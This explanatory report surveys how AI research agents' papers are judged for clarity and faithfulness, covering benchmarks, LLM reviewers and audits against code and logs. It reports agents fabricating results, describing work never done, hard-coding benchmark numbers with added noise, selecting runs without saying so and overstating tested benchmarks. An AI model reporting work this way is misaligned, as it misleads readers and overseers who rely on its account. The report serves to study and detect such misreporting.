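# Evaluating AI-written research reports for clarity and faithful reporting of results

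## What makes a research report clear and faithful?

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, runs them and writes up the results with little or no human help. Most combine a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text and code, with software that lets it search the literature, run programs and typeset documents. They work mainly in machine learning and other computational fields, where the whole experiment can happen on a computer. They quickly produce papers that look like ordinary scientific ones. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field through June 2026, cites one system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. The survey concludes that agents produce plausible results faster than they can establish that the results are correct.

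The clarity of an AI-written paper is how well a reader can follow what the agent did, found and concluded. Its faithfulness is a separate quality, how closely that account matches the files the agent left behind. People who rely on the paper often never open those files. But the files usually exist, whereas a human author's abandoned scripts and half-finished runs seldom do, so an outsider can check the agent's account against them.

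### From a training run to the abstract

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents write follow-ups to published science papers, defines a submission as the paper, the code behind it and the execution logs (the line-by-line printout of a program at work). *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the released folders, also lists configuration files (the settings of each run) and result files with the measured values. Everything in the folder besides the paper counts as the run's artifacts.

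In an invented example, someone asks an agent whether deleting duplicate texts from the training data improves a small program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The agent trains the program five times on the full data, as a baseline, and five times on the data without duplicates. Each run uses a different random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. On reviews held back for testing, the five baseline runs score 84.1, 84.6, 83.9, 84.4 and 84.0%, a mean of 84.2%. The five runs without duplicates score 85.0, 84.3, 86.1, 84.7 and 84.9%, a mean of 85.0%.

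That last mean reaches the paper in several steps. At the end of each run, the code writes a score to the log and saves it in a result file under a name such as "test accuracy". Another script averages the scores from the five files and saves the mean, 0.850, in a summary file. The agent may then type the number into the paper or insert it with a macro, a named placeholder that the typesetting program replaces with the stored value. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that agents often use macros. Either way, the abstract ends up with the sentence "Removing duplicates raises test accuracy from 84.2% to 85.0% (means of five runs)."

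Errors can enter at every step between a run and the report. The averaging script may open the wrong folder, or the summary may have been written before the agent fixed a bug and reran everything. A macro prevents typing errors, but the right value can still end up in the wrong sentence. A number's provenance is the recorded link back to the run that produced it.

The abstract's sentence also contains several claims (individually checkable statements), and different claims need different evidence. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, distinguish four types. A numerical claim must trace to a recorded output, and a methodological claim to the code that implements it. A citation claim needs a real publication whose content matches the description. A conclusion, such as "removing duplicates helps", must follow from other supported claims. Meng and colleagues also warn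 that when agents work in stages, an early error can pass into every later section, and the finished paper then looks coherent because it repeats the same mistake consistently.

### Clarity, faithfulness and good design come apart

A research report can be clear without being faithful. Suppose an abstract reads "Removing duplicates raises test accuracy from 84.2% to 86.1%." The sentence is easy to understand, but it is unfaithful if 84.2% is the average of the baseline runs and 86.1% is the best single run without duplicates.

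Now suppose the agent prints all ten scores in a table with rows labelled "run_3" and "run_7b", and never explains which runs had the duplicates removed. The paper is faithful because each number matches its file, but a reader cannot tell whether the idea worked.

A paper can also be clear and faithful about a poor experiment. For example, the agent might have tuned the training settings for the runs without duplicates, left the baseline on default settings, said so in the methods section, and reported both means correctly. The gain of 0.8 points may come entirely from the tuning. Weak design is not a reporting fault unless the conclusion claims more than the experiment showed. The files support "We measured a gap of 0.8 points under these settings" but not "removing duplicates improves accuracy."

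A faithful report does not have to recount everything the researcher did, either. In 1963 the immunologist Peter Medawar argued on BBC radio that the scientific paper is a fraud because its orderly structure gives a false picture of how research happens. In *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?*, Tregoning (2026) revives the complaint for the age of AI. But if all tidying counted as misreporting, every paper would fail. A workable test is whether an omission would change a reader's view of the result. The agent in the example may leave out that its script crashed twice before it ran, but it must report a second collection of reviews on which removing duplicates made the scores worse.

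### Kinds of mismatch

A mismatch is any disagreement between paper and artifacts, whatever its cause. The invented study could contain all of these:

| Sentence in the paper | Contents of the artifacts | Kind of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| "We checked 200 deleted reviews by hand." | No trace of such a check | Work never done |
| "We deleted reviews with similar meaning." | Code that deletes only exact copies | Method differs from code |
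| "On news articles, accuracy reached 91.3%." | A news run that crashed before testing, and no 91.3 in any file | Invented number |
| "Test accuracy was 88.4%." | 0.884, saved as accuracy on the training reviews | Misattributed number |
| "Without duplicates, accuracy is 86.1%." | Five runs with a mean of 85.0% | Undisclosed selection of runs |

A report can look more careful by describing work that was never done. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents an agent that compared two historical texts and reported, as a robustness check, a catalogue of 30 passages from one and 14 from the other. The code contained no catalogue, only 10 and 11 features that the agent had scored itself. An LLM that graded the report gave it full marks. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a related fault, plan/execution mismatch, such as a baseline named in the plan but missing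 from the code. Dropping a planned baseline is a reporting fault only if the paper still implies that the comparison took place.

No methods section mentions every line of code, so evaluators have to judge how much simplification is acceptable. When Meng and colleagues audit papers, they accept simplification and count only a fundamentally different algorithm as a misalignment. If the example's script ignores capital letters when it compares reviews, the paper can leave that out. But matching by meaning and matching by exact copy are different algorithms and would delete different reviews.

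Invented and misattributed numbers look the same to a reader but need different checks. Searching the files for an invented number, such as 91.3, finds nothing, but searching for a misattributed one, such as 88.4, finds a match and gives false reassurance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give two real examples. One agent's paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and a result file contained 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits", which supports the claim. Another paper credited a model with a score of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting, not a result. Misattribution was more common than invention in their labelled sample.

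A reported value that is missing from the artifacts isn't necessarily invented, because the agent may have computed it without saving it. A claim is unverifiable if the artifacts neither support nor contradict it. Fabrication is a stronger charge, meaning that the agent reported a result it had not produced as described.

Undisclosed selection is the hardest of the five to see, because the number is real and its label may be correct, but the report leaves out the choice behind it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source research agents on an artificial classification task and found that both sometimes used only part of the supplied data, or made up data, without mentioning it in the paper. Both also used a scoring step with access to the test results to choose which experiments to report. Selective reporting covers all such cases,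 whether the agent chose among runs, datasets or metrics.

Studies use these words differently, so their fabrication rates may not be comparable. *FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) applies "fabrication" to any discrepancy between the described method and the code, or between the reported results and those from rerunning the code. By that definition, the "similar meaning" sentence in the table is a fabrication.

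### How the question arose

In *The AI Scientist* (August 2024), Lu, Lu and colleagues presented what they described as the first system to automate machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. The company Sakana AI built it with university researchers. People supplied a small working training program as a template. The system proposed ideas, edited the template, ran up to five rounds of experiments and took notes after each one, as in a laboratory journal. It then drew plots and used them and the notes to fill in a conference paper section by section. Each paper cost under $15.

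The developers closely checked one paper, a study of a generative model on simple two-dimensional data. The main results table matched the logs exactly, down to the rounding. But the paper named a type of graphics processor that the system had not used and had no way of knowing about. On one dataset an error measure got worse, rising from 0.090 to 0.093, yet the paper reported this as a "3.3% improvement". Some results were labeled "Run 2", a name left over from the logs that meant nothing to a reader.

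An earlier version had done worse, sometimes inventing a whole table of ablation results when it had not run any ablations (experiments that remove one component to see whether it matters). Its writing instructions had required ablation studies and confidence intervals, and the developers changed them to allow only results the system had directly observed. They also advised readers not to take the papers' scientific content at face value.

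*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, February 2025) reports the first independent test of the system, on energy-efficient recommendation algorithms. Of twelve ideas, five failed on coding errors and seven became manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or hallucinated numbers. One experiment was meant to test a variant of cross-validation that needs less computation. Cross-validation estimates accuracy by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. The system planned to try four values of a parameter called e, but its code kept e at 2 throughout and never reran the standard method for comparison. The results showed the variant outperforming the standard method, which its design makes impossible. Seven manuscripts on one small dataset, made with a 2024 model, are too few to establish a general error rate. The paper's lasting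 contribution is its recommendation that researchers publish an agent's full logs, including abandoned runs, with the agent's paper.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, April 2025) describes version 2 of the system, which dropped the human-written template and explored many variants of an experiment in parallel. It stored each variant's script, metrics, error messages and figures, and repeated the best experiments with new seeds to obtain means and standard deviations. The team submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, where reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which. One paper, which reported a negative result, received an average score of 6.33, above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The team's own review found problems the reviewers had not raised, including inaccurate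 figure captions. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) still lists hallucinations among the system's common failures.

### The measuring tools

Beel and colleagues could read seven manuscripts themselves, but studies of hundreds of papers usually rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades each submission. The judge often uses a rubric, which breaks a broad question into small ones that it can answer one at a time. For the film-review study, one item might be whether every accuracy in the results table traces to a result file, and another whether the code deletes duplicates as the methods section describes. Paper-only review gives the judge only the text, figures and tables, while artifact-aware review also includes the code, logs and result files.

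A submission's result depends on the scoring rule as well as the questions. Lee and colleagues compute the share of items a submission passes, then grade it in two ways. Strict grading requires it to pass every item, while a looser grading requires 90%. A submission that passes nine of ten integrity items therefore fails the strict grading but passes the looser one.

Checkers also make mistakes, and precision and recall measure two different kinds. Suppose the film-review paper contains 20 numerical claims, and careful human readers find that 15 trace to the right source. An automatic checker certifies 10 claims as traceable, 9 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of certified claims that are traceable, is 9/10, or 90%. Its recall, the share of traceable claims that it certifies, is 9/15, or 60%. Some studies combine the two in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),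 which is 0.72 here.

Both figures depend on what the checker is supposed to find. If its job is to detect mismatches, the 10 claims it left uncertified count as its detections. Only 4 of these are real mismatches, so its precision is 40%. It caught 4 of the 5 mismatches, so its recall is 80%. Treating "not certified" as "false" would wrongly label the other 6 claims as false.

The human labels need checking as well, and for that researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

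κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if each reader assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose one reader marks 15 of the 20 claims traceable, another marks 14, and they agree on 17, so p_o is 0.85. By chance, both would say "traceable" 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 of the time and "not traceable" 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 of the time, so p_e is 0.60. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

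Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict dominates. In *Into the Unknown*, 114 of 135 submissions failed the integrity check. A judge that failed every submission without reading it would match the official verdicts 84% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

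## How can the quality of the writing be measured apart from the quality of the research?

When one agent chooses the question, runs the experiments and writes the paper, a low score for the paper does not show which step went wrong. If nobody can follow the results section of the film-review paper, the agent may have explained ten good runs badly. Or the runs may have crashed, restarted and contradicted each other, and better writing could only have described those problems more clearly.

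Bad writing can also lower the score of good research. *PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song et al., 2026) used 200 papers that two leading conferences had accepted in 2025. An LLM reduced each paper to a short summary of the idea and a log of the results, like the notes its authors might have started from. Several AI systems then wrote new papers from these notes, so each new paper was based on the same experiments as the original.

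One AI reviewer gave the original ICLR papers an average soundness score of 2.76 out of 4 and accepted 63% of them. When an LLM wrote the papers from the notes in a single pass, the average fell to 1.76 and the acceptance rate to 4%. A second AI reviewer's soundness scores fell less, from 3.05 to 2.71. Some of the drop is fair, because the notes leave out details of the method that a reviewer would want. But soundness scores are meant to judge the experiments, and they fell even though the experiments had not changed.

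Evaluators can separate the quality of the writing from the quality of the research by giving every writer the same research materials and grading only the resulting reports.

### Rewriting a published paper

The fullest version of this approach is *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026). They reduce a published paper to notes, ask an agent to write the paper again from them, and compare the result with the original. The agent receives an overview of the motivation, method and main results, averaging 463 words, and a template with only the original section headings. It also gets the original figures and tables with their captions cut to a few words, the bibliography with an abstract for each entry, and any code released with the paper.

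The benchmark PaperWrite-Bench contains 51 papers from leading conferences of 2025 and 2026. Thirty-two propose a new method, 12 introduce a benchmark and 7 do both. Twenty-one are about machine learning, 21 are about computer vision, and the other nine are about multimedia or language processing. An LLM wrote the overviews, and the researchers checked that each had enough information to rebuild the paper.

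The presentation score comes from a rubric for each section. Before any agent writes, GPT-5.4 reads the original and lists the points that a rewritten section must contain, and the researchers correct the list. Sections have between 10 and 15 items on average. For example, EgoLife, one of the 51 papers, presents a dataset of everyday life filmed through smart glasses. One item requires its dataset section to mention "a week-long recording of six volunteers living in a custom environment". The overview already includes these facts, so the item tests whether the agent carries them into the right section.

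GPT-5.4 then scores each item from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully and accurately described). Figures and tables count as items too. A figure gets a 5 if it appears in the same section as in the original, and a 1 if the new paper never refers to it.

This rubric measures coverage more than clarity. A section could include all its required points in a confusing order and still score well. To check the scores against human judgement, Miyai and colleagues had three experienced conference reviewers compare 72 pairs of rewritten papers. Kendall's τ between the rubric scores and the reviewers' preferences was 0.578, on a scale from −1 (opposite preferences) to 1 (identical ones). Without ties, that would mean agreement on about 79% of pairs. Miyai and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to a subjective bias among reviewers toward concise text over detailed explanation. But a preference for the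 shorter paper is partly a judgement about clarity, and a rubric that gives points for each included detail cannot reward concision.

### Counting contradictions

False statements are counted separately, in two stages. First, GPT-5.4 extracts every checkable claim from the new paper and compares it with the original. A claim is supported if the original states or implies it, contradictory if the original conflicts with it, and neutral if the original doesn't address it but the claim is reasonable. GPT-5.4 also separates major contradictions, such as a wrong number or a wrong description of the method, from minor ones, such as loose wording. Second, a coding agent with access to the original's source files and code rechecks every flagged claim and removes the flags that were mistaken.

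The hallucination score is the number of major contradictions that remain, so "hallucination" has a narrow meaning here. Claims are checked against the published paper, just as an audit of new research checks them against the artifacts.

The researchers reviewed 97 flagged claims by hand and found that 96% were real errors, which is the checker's precision. They did not measure its recall because finding every error in a paper by hand takes too much work, so nobody knows how many it missed.

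One of the 51 papers describes PINO, a method for animating groups of people. Of the paper's two rewritten versions, the one by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had 13 major contradictions flagged by the checker. In that version, the method searches for a good animation with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.01 and at most 50 steps, but the original used 0.003 and 100 steps. Anyone who tried to reproduce PINO from this version would start with the wrong settings. The headline results are correct, but the agent had those in the supplied tables.

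The last check compares the two reference lists, treating the original's citations as correct, and combines precision and recall into an F1 score. A citation that matches no entry in the supplied bibliography counts as invented.

### The trade-off between presentation and accuracy

Miyai and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each with an older and a newer model. They also ran Claude Code as a team of several agents. The table gives averages per paper.

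| Agent and model | Presentation (1–5) | Major contradictions | Citation F1 | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 3.26 | 10.2 | 0.39 | 0.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.59 | 3.0 | 0.56 | 0.0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 3.49 | 12.0 | 0.34 | 3.5 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 10.4 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Claude Code team, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.82 | 9.8 | 0.66 | 0.2 |

With the newer models, Claude Code presented the research better than Codex but contradicted the original more than ten times per paper, compared with about three times for Codex. Most errors were in the parts that readers are least likely to check. The Sonnet 4.6 papers averaged 10.4 contradictions, of which 8.3 were in the method and experiment sections and 0.2 were in the abstract.

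The clear trade-off that Miyai and colleagues describe rests on one pair of models. Codex with GPT-5 made about as many errors as Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and its presentation was the worst of all. Both companies' newer models improved on both measures, so better presentation does not have to reduce accuracy. Each agent ran only its own company's models, so we can't tell from the results whether the model or the surrounding software made the difference.

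The gap probably exists because a more detailed paper has more chances both to earn rubric points and to be wrong. The Codex version of PINO gives no learning rate, but it gives the correct 100 steps and mentions the released code as its basis. It had 3 major contradictions and a presentation score of 3.67, compared with 13 and 3.95 for the Claude Code version. The contradiction count is per paper, not per claim, so leaving out details can lower it.

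*ReasFlow* (2026) tests writing agents on applied mathematics. It gives all the systems the same materials and scores them separately for faithfulness, coverage, writing quality and readiness for submission. ReasLingo with GPT-5.4 ranked third for faithfulness but tenth for coverage, because its paper left out most of the core algorithm and the experiments. A high faithfulness score is therefore not very informative without a coverage score.

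The number of contradictions also depends on how much the notes leave out. On 12 of the papers, Miyai and colleagues replaced the usual overview with one of about 1,500 words. Errors by Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 9.8 to 2.3 per paper, and its presentation score rose from 3.83 to 4.17. Most of its errors had apparently come from filling gaps, such as a missing learning rate, with plausible values. Errors by the older Sonnet 4 fell only from 8.8 to 5.8, so it must have made many mistakes for other reasons. The figure of ten hallucinations per paper therefore applies to these models with short notes, not to AI-written papers in general.

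### The limits of a published source

This method requires the original paper as a reference answer. New research has none, as Lee and colleagues point out about open scientific problems, so an evaluator has to check a new paper against the code and logs instead.

Checking against a reference answer still misses some invented claims, because a claim that is missing from the original but sounds reasonable counts as neutral and doesn't lower the score. The Claude Code version of PINO, for example, reports that generating a two-person animation takes about 90 seconds on a particular graphics processor. None of its 13 flagged errors concerns this sentence. Either the original gives the same time or the checker accepted a number that isn't there, and the score would be the same either way. In an audit against logs, a running time that appears in no file would at least count as unverifiable.

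The notes also come from a finished, successful study, so someone else has already chosen which runs to report, left out failed attempts and settled on the conclusion. In the film-review example, the notes would give the gain from 84.2% to 85.0%, but would mention the drop in accuracy on the second collection of reviews only if the original paper had. An agent that has just run its own experiment has to decide whether to mention a crash or a disappointing result. Paper Reconstruction Evaluation doesn't test that decision, so a low count of contradictions is no evidence that the agent would report its own failures.

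Finally, an agent may remember the original paper from its training data. The sample overview of EgoLife even includes the paper's title. Song and colleagues took more care to prevent this, removing titles, authors and citations from their notes and giving every system a prompt against drawing on memorised papers. If memory helped in PaperWrite-Bench, the same agents would make more errors when writing up unfamiliar work.

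### Scoring each stage of new research

Another approach uses new research and scores each stage separately. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes 201 research topics from machine-learning workshops and divides the work into forming an idea, writing a proposal, running experiments and writing the paper. Each stage starts from the output of the one before. For the writing stage, the model receives the idea, a literature review, the proposal, and a coding agent's report and figures.

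Three models from 2025 wrote papers on ten hand-picked topics. Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the papers from 1 to 10 for consistency with the earlier stages, clarity, completeness and soundness, and gave an overall score. Clarity covered whether the writing is understandable, the argument logical and the structure easy to follow. A clarity score of 7 or 8 meant that a paper had only minor problems of structure or coherence. Average clarity was 7.25 for o4-mini, 7.80 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model's average soundness score was about two points lower.

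The stages are not fully separate, however, because the writer works from whatever the coding agent produced. In 8 of the 10 experiments, Claude Code (running Claude 3.7 Sonnet) based its results on synthetic or placeholder data instead of running the planned experiment. The logs showed that when a program crashed or a software package was missing, the agent often generated simulated results, even though its instructions prohibited fake data. Some made-up results could be spotted without the logs, as when one human reviewer noticed that a random baseline had scored 0.65 instead of close to 0.5.

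This is the source of the often-quoted 80% fabrication rate. It covers ten topics and a coding agent from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. *FabScore*, by Zhao and colleagues, is a later audit of papers written by the same research system.

A writer that receives fabricated results can report them exactly and still produce a false paper. The paper would score high on consistency because it matches its inputs, but low on soundness because the writing rubric also covers whether the experimental results are valid. The writer then loses points for something the coding agent did. Chen and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that weak experiments may explain why no model averaged above 7 overall. Of the four scores, clarity depends least on the earlier stages.

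### Clarity scores from LLMs and from people

One problem with the clarity scores is that they barely vary. Chen and colleagues also had the three models carry research from idea to finished paper, and average clarity ranged from 7.40 to 7.75, while average soundness ranged from 3.35 to 4.05. Claude gave all ten o4-mini papers exactly 8 for clarity, so those scores can't help anyone choose between them.

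The judges may also favour their own writing. In the writing stage, Gemini scored its own papers highest for clarity (7.8, against 7.1 for Claude's), and Claude did the same (8.5, against 8.3 for Gemini's). With ten papers per model, these gaps could be due to chance. Averaging the two judges' scores hides the pattern.

Chen and colleagues tested their LLM judge against ten experienced reviewers, two of whom scored each paper. They compared the gap between the two reviewers' scores with the gap between a reviewer's score and the LLM's. The LLM's gaps were not significantly larger for any of the five scores, including clarity. This is limited support for the judge, because a small study can miss a real difference, and if nearly all clarity scores fall around 7 or 8, any two judges will seem to agree. The reviewers also used the rubric for complete research projects, so the writing-stage rubric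 remains untested.

Newer AI reviewers also give generous scores. One of the two that Song and colleagues used gave their own writing system 3.75 out of 4 for clarity on the computer-vision papers, compared with 3.54 for the published originals. The other scored the system just below the originals, at 3.40 against 3.44. The system revises each draft in response to simulated peer review and keeps only changes that do not lower the score, so its papers have already been selected for qualities that AI reviewers score highly. Still, people who compared papers side by side preferred its papers to those of the other automated systems, by margins of 14 to 38 percentage points in overall quality.

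Experts who know the research question well can be much harsher. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions. The researchers who wrote those submissions then reviewed the agent's papers. On a scale of 1 to 4, they gave one paper 1 for clarity and the other 2, and complained that the writing was dense and made it hard to tell what mattered. The paper that got 1 for clarity got 3 for originality, so the reviewers were not simply scoring it low on everything because they disliked the research.

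Two papers cannot settle whether LLM judges overrate clarity, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The study also offers a possible explanation for the dense prose. The agents revised their drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review, and they mostly responded to negative feedback by adding caveats to their existing findings. Each caveat may have made the paper more accurate, but together they could make the result hard to find.

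## Can a reviewer who sees only the paper detect misreporting?

A reviewer who has only the paper can catch errors that are visible in it. In the film-review study, the abstract might give 85.0% where the results table has 84.7%, or the conclusion might make a claim about all kinds of text when the agent tested only reviews. A result can also be implausible, like the random baseline in *MLR-Bench* that scored 0.65 instead of about 0.5. But if the agent reports its best run as the mean throughout the paper, the reviewer needs the result files to detect the error.

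The evidence so far suggests that AI reviewers are poor at spotting misreporting from the paper alone. Human experts notice conclusions that go beyond the evidence, but they can't check the numbers without the files either.

### An AI reviewer that reads the PDF

*Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, by Jiang and Ng, describes the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an online tool that reviews research papers. The tool converts the PDF to text, searches for related papers, summarises the most relevant ones and writes a review. It does not receive code, logs or result files. To produce an overall score, an LLM rates the paper on seven qualities, including the soundness of the experiments, the clarity of the writing and whether the evidence supports the claims, and a linear formula combines the ratings. Jiang and Ng fitted the formula to human reviewers' scores for 150 submissions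 to the 2025 ICLR conference and tested it on 147 others.

On the test papers, the Spearman correlation between the tool's scores and one human reviewer's scores was 0.42, where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones. The correlation between two human reviewers was 0.41. So the tool agreed with a human reviewer about as well as another human did, but neither agreed very closely.

Jiang and Ng also tested how well the score predicts acceptance. A randomly chosen accepted paper outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 75% of the time, compared with 84% for a single human reviewer's score. As they point out, the human scores had an advantage because the conference had used them to help decide which papers to accept.

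None of this measures whether the tool can detect misreporting. The formula imitates the scores of conference reviewers, who rarely check a paper's logs.

### AI-written papers that score like human submissions

The largest comparison of reviews with and without the files comes from *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Cornell University. Their test setup, ResearchArena, gave 13 computer science topics to three coding agents: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Moonshot's Kimi Code with K2.5. Each agent worked on each topic three times, for a total of 117 papers, 39 per agent. The agents chose their own questions, ran the experiments, and wrote and revised the papers. They had only short guidelines, including a rule that every number in the paper must match the experiment results exactly.

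The researchers then assessed each paper in three ways:

- The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored the PDF.
- All three agents reviewed the paper with read-only access to its code, logs and result files. Their instructions were to compare every number in the tables with the result file and to look up the references online.
- Two of the researchers examined the paper, the files and the AI reviews together. They concentrated on integrity because a number either matches the file or does not, whereas novelty is a matter of opinion.

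For comparison, the Stanford tool also scored 200 human-written ICLR 2025 submissions, half accepted and half rejected, and 102 papers by FARS, a research system from the company Analemma.

Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10. Human submissions to a leading conference averaged 5.42, when accepted and rejected papers are weighted to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. FARS averaged 5.06, Codex 4.93 and Kimi Code 4.24. On these scores alone, Claude Code's papers matched the average human submission, in a project that cost about $9 per paper.

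But the same tool barely separated accepted human papers from rejected ones. It gave them average scores of 5.59 and 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, while the human reviewers had given them 6.54 and 5.02, a gap of 1.52. Claude Code's average fell between the tool's two averages, but we can conclude little from this because the two are so close.

Comparing the gaps directly exaggerates the tool's weakness. The human scores determined which papers the conference accepted, so a large gap in those scores was almost guaranteed. A formula fitted to noisy scores also gives predictions that bunch around the average, so 0.25 points on the tool's scale means more than 0.25 points on the human one. But the tool's scores for accepted and rejected papers still overlap a lot. If the scores follow a bell curve, the reported averages and spreads imply that an accepted paper would outscore a rejected one only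 about 60% of the time, well below the 75% that Jiang and Ng measured on their own sample.

The tool's written reviews were less favourable to the agents than its scores. The tool gives no verdict, so Zhang and colleagues read every review and labelled its recommendation as accept or reject. By this count, the tool recommended accepting 76% of the human papers that the conference had accepted, 52% of those it had rejected, 41% of Claude Code's papers, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's. Yet Claude Code's papers had an average score similar to that of human submissions.

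### What the files showed

The scores fell when the reviewers could see the files. The table also gives the results of the researchers' own inspection.

| Agent | Paper-only score | Score with files | Papers with a mismatch | Papers with a false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Zhang and colleagues use "fabricated results" for mismatches in settings as well as in results. For example, they count a training setting in the text that differs from the configuration file. They also count real publications cited with the wrong details as false references.

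The paper-only scores did not track honesty. Claude Code had the highest score and about six times as many papers with a mismatch as Codex. Its higher score is partly fair, because the score covers much more than honesty and Codex often ran small studies that it called pilots. The researchers judged 41% of Codex's papers underpowered, compared with 26% of Claude Code's, meaning that the experiments were too limited, for instance because they used one small dataset or a single random seed. But a reader can see from the paper that a study is small and can't see that a number is missing from the files. An agent that runs a modest experiment and reports it accurately can therefore score lower than one that exaggerates.

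Reviewers who have a paper's files do not always use them well. In one paper, on the steps a compiler uses to optimise programs, Claude Code claimed to have tested 87 benchmark programs, but the files supported only 20. The Stanford tool gave the paper 5.60, about the same as the average accepted human paper. The reviewers with the files gave it 5.33, well above Claude Code's average, although their instructions made such a mismatch grounds for automatic rejection.

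Other papers scored much lower when reviewers had the files. A Kimi Code paper on privacy in compressed models scored 5.30 from the PDF and 0 from all three reviewers with the files. In another Kimi Code paper, on adapting image models to new conditions, the researchers found that the code contained hard-coded benchmark results and added random variation to them to produce the "measurements" for individual runs. The Stanford tool gave that paper 4.40, the same score it gave many of Kimi Code's papers.

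For all three agents, scores fell further on topics that needed graphics processors, such as computer vision, than on other topics. Codex's average on the topics that needed them fell from 5.16 without the files to 4.50 with them, while its average on the others barely changed (4.55 without and 4.53 with). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agents write more polished papers in these popular fields, but that the experiments are harder to run correctly.

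### How much of the drop came from the files?

Both the files and the scoring method differed between the two sets of scores. The Stanford tool uses its own formula, while the three agents followed a guideline that allowed only even scores and set the bar for acceptance at 8.

The agents also differed in severity. Across the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. This 2.8-point spread is more than three times the largest drop in the table. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer with the files, Claude Code's papers would have averaged 6.2, higher than their score from the PDF alone. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on which agents were on the panel.

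Nobody reviewed the 200 human papers with their files, so we don't know how far human scores would have fallen under the same scrutiny. In a cleaner test, the same reviewer would see each paper with and without the logs, as in Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's study of undisclosed selection.

The mismatch rates are stronger evidence than the drop in scores because people measured them by comparing the papers with the files. Whatever the true size of the drop, the rates show that many of the papers had faults that someone reading only the PDF could not have found.

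### Credit for admitting failure

Zhang and colleagues also noticed that AI reviewers, with or without the files, counted candour about negative results as a strength. The researchers say human reviewers would not. They give no figures for this, but their list of titles and scores allows a rough check. Three Claude Code papers have "negative result" in the title, and their paper-only scores average 5.97, compared with 5.45 for all Claude Code papers. Five Codex papers have "negative" in the title, and their average of 4.94 is almost the same as Codex's overall average. The samples are tiny, and any bonus for candour seems uneven across the two systems.

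The AI reviewers' generosity toward negative results is the better policy in one respect. A faithful report has to include disappointing results, and reviewers who mark papers down for them give agents a reason to hide them. But an honest tone is easy to write, and a reviewer with only the PDF can't tell whether the agent ran an adequate experiment that failed or gave up after a weak one, since the two papers might read the same. The reviewers with the files could have checked, but their guideline said that negative results with honest analysis can be significant, so some of their generosity may reflect the instructions.

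### Papers with no experiments behind them

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng et al., 2025) tested an extreme case, in which GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers without running any experiments and invented every result. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed each paper from its text, and the researchers averaged their scores.

To turn scores into decisions, the team first had the same three models score 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. They set a strict cutoff of 7 out of 10, which came closest to matching the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. They also set a looser cutoff of 6.67, above which a paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by the human reviewers.

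The researchers tried six ways of presenting the invented results. At the strict cutoff, the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the papers, depending on the presentation. At the looser one, they accepted between 49% and 82%. Papers with no research behind them therefore did at least as well as real submissions had done. (The abstract in the 2026 conference record of *BadScientist* gives the highest rate as 18%, but no such rate appears in the paper's main results, where the maximum is 82%.)

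Depending on the presentation, at least one reviewer raised a concern about integrity for 31% to 52% of the papers. Nearly all of these concerns came from o3. The warnings in the review text often had little effect on the score. When o3 raised a concern, it still scored the paper high enough for acceptance in 26% to 52% of cases. For o4-mini the share was at least half under every presentation and sometimes 100%, but it raised so few concerns that these figures rest on very few papers.

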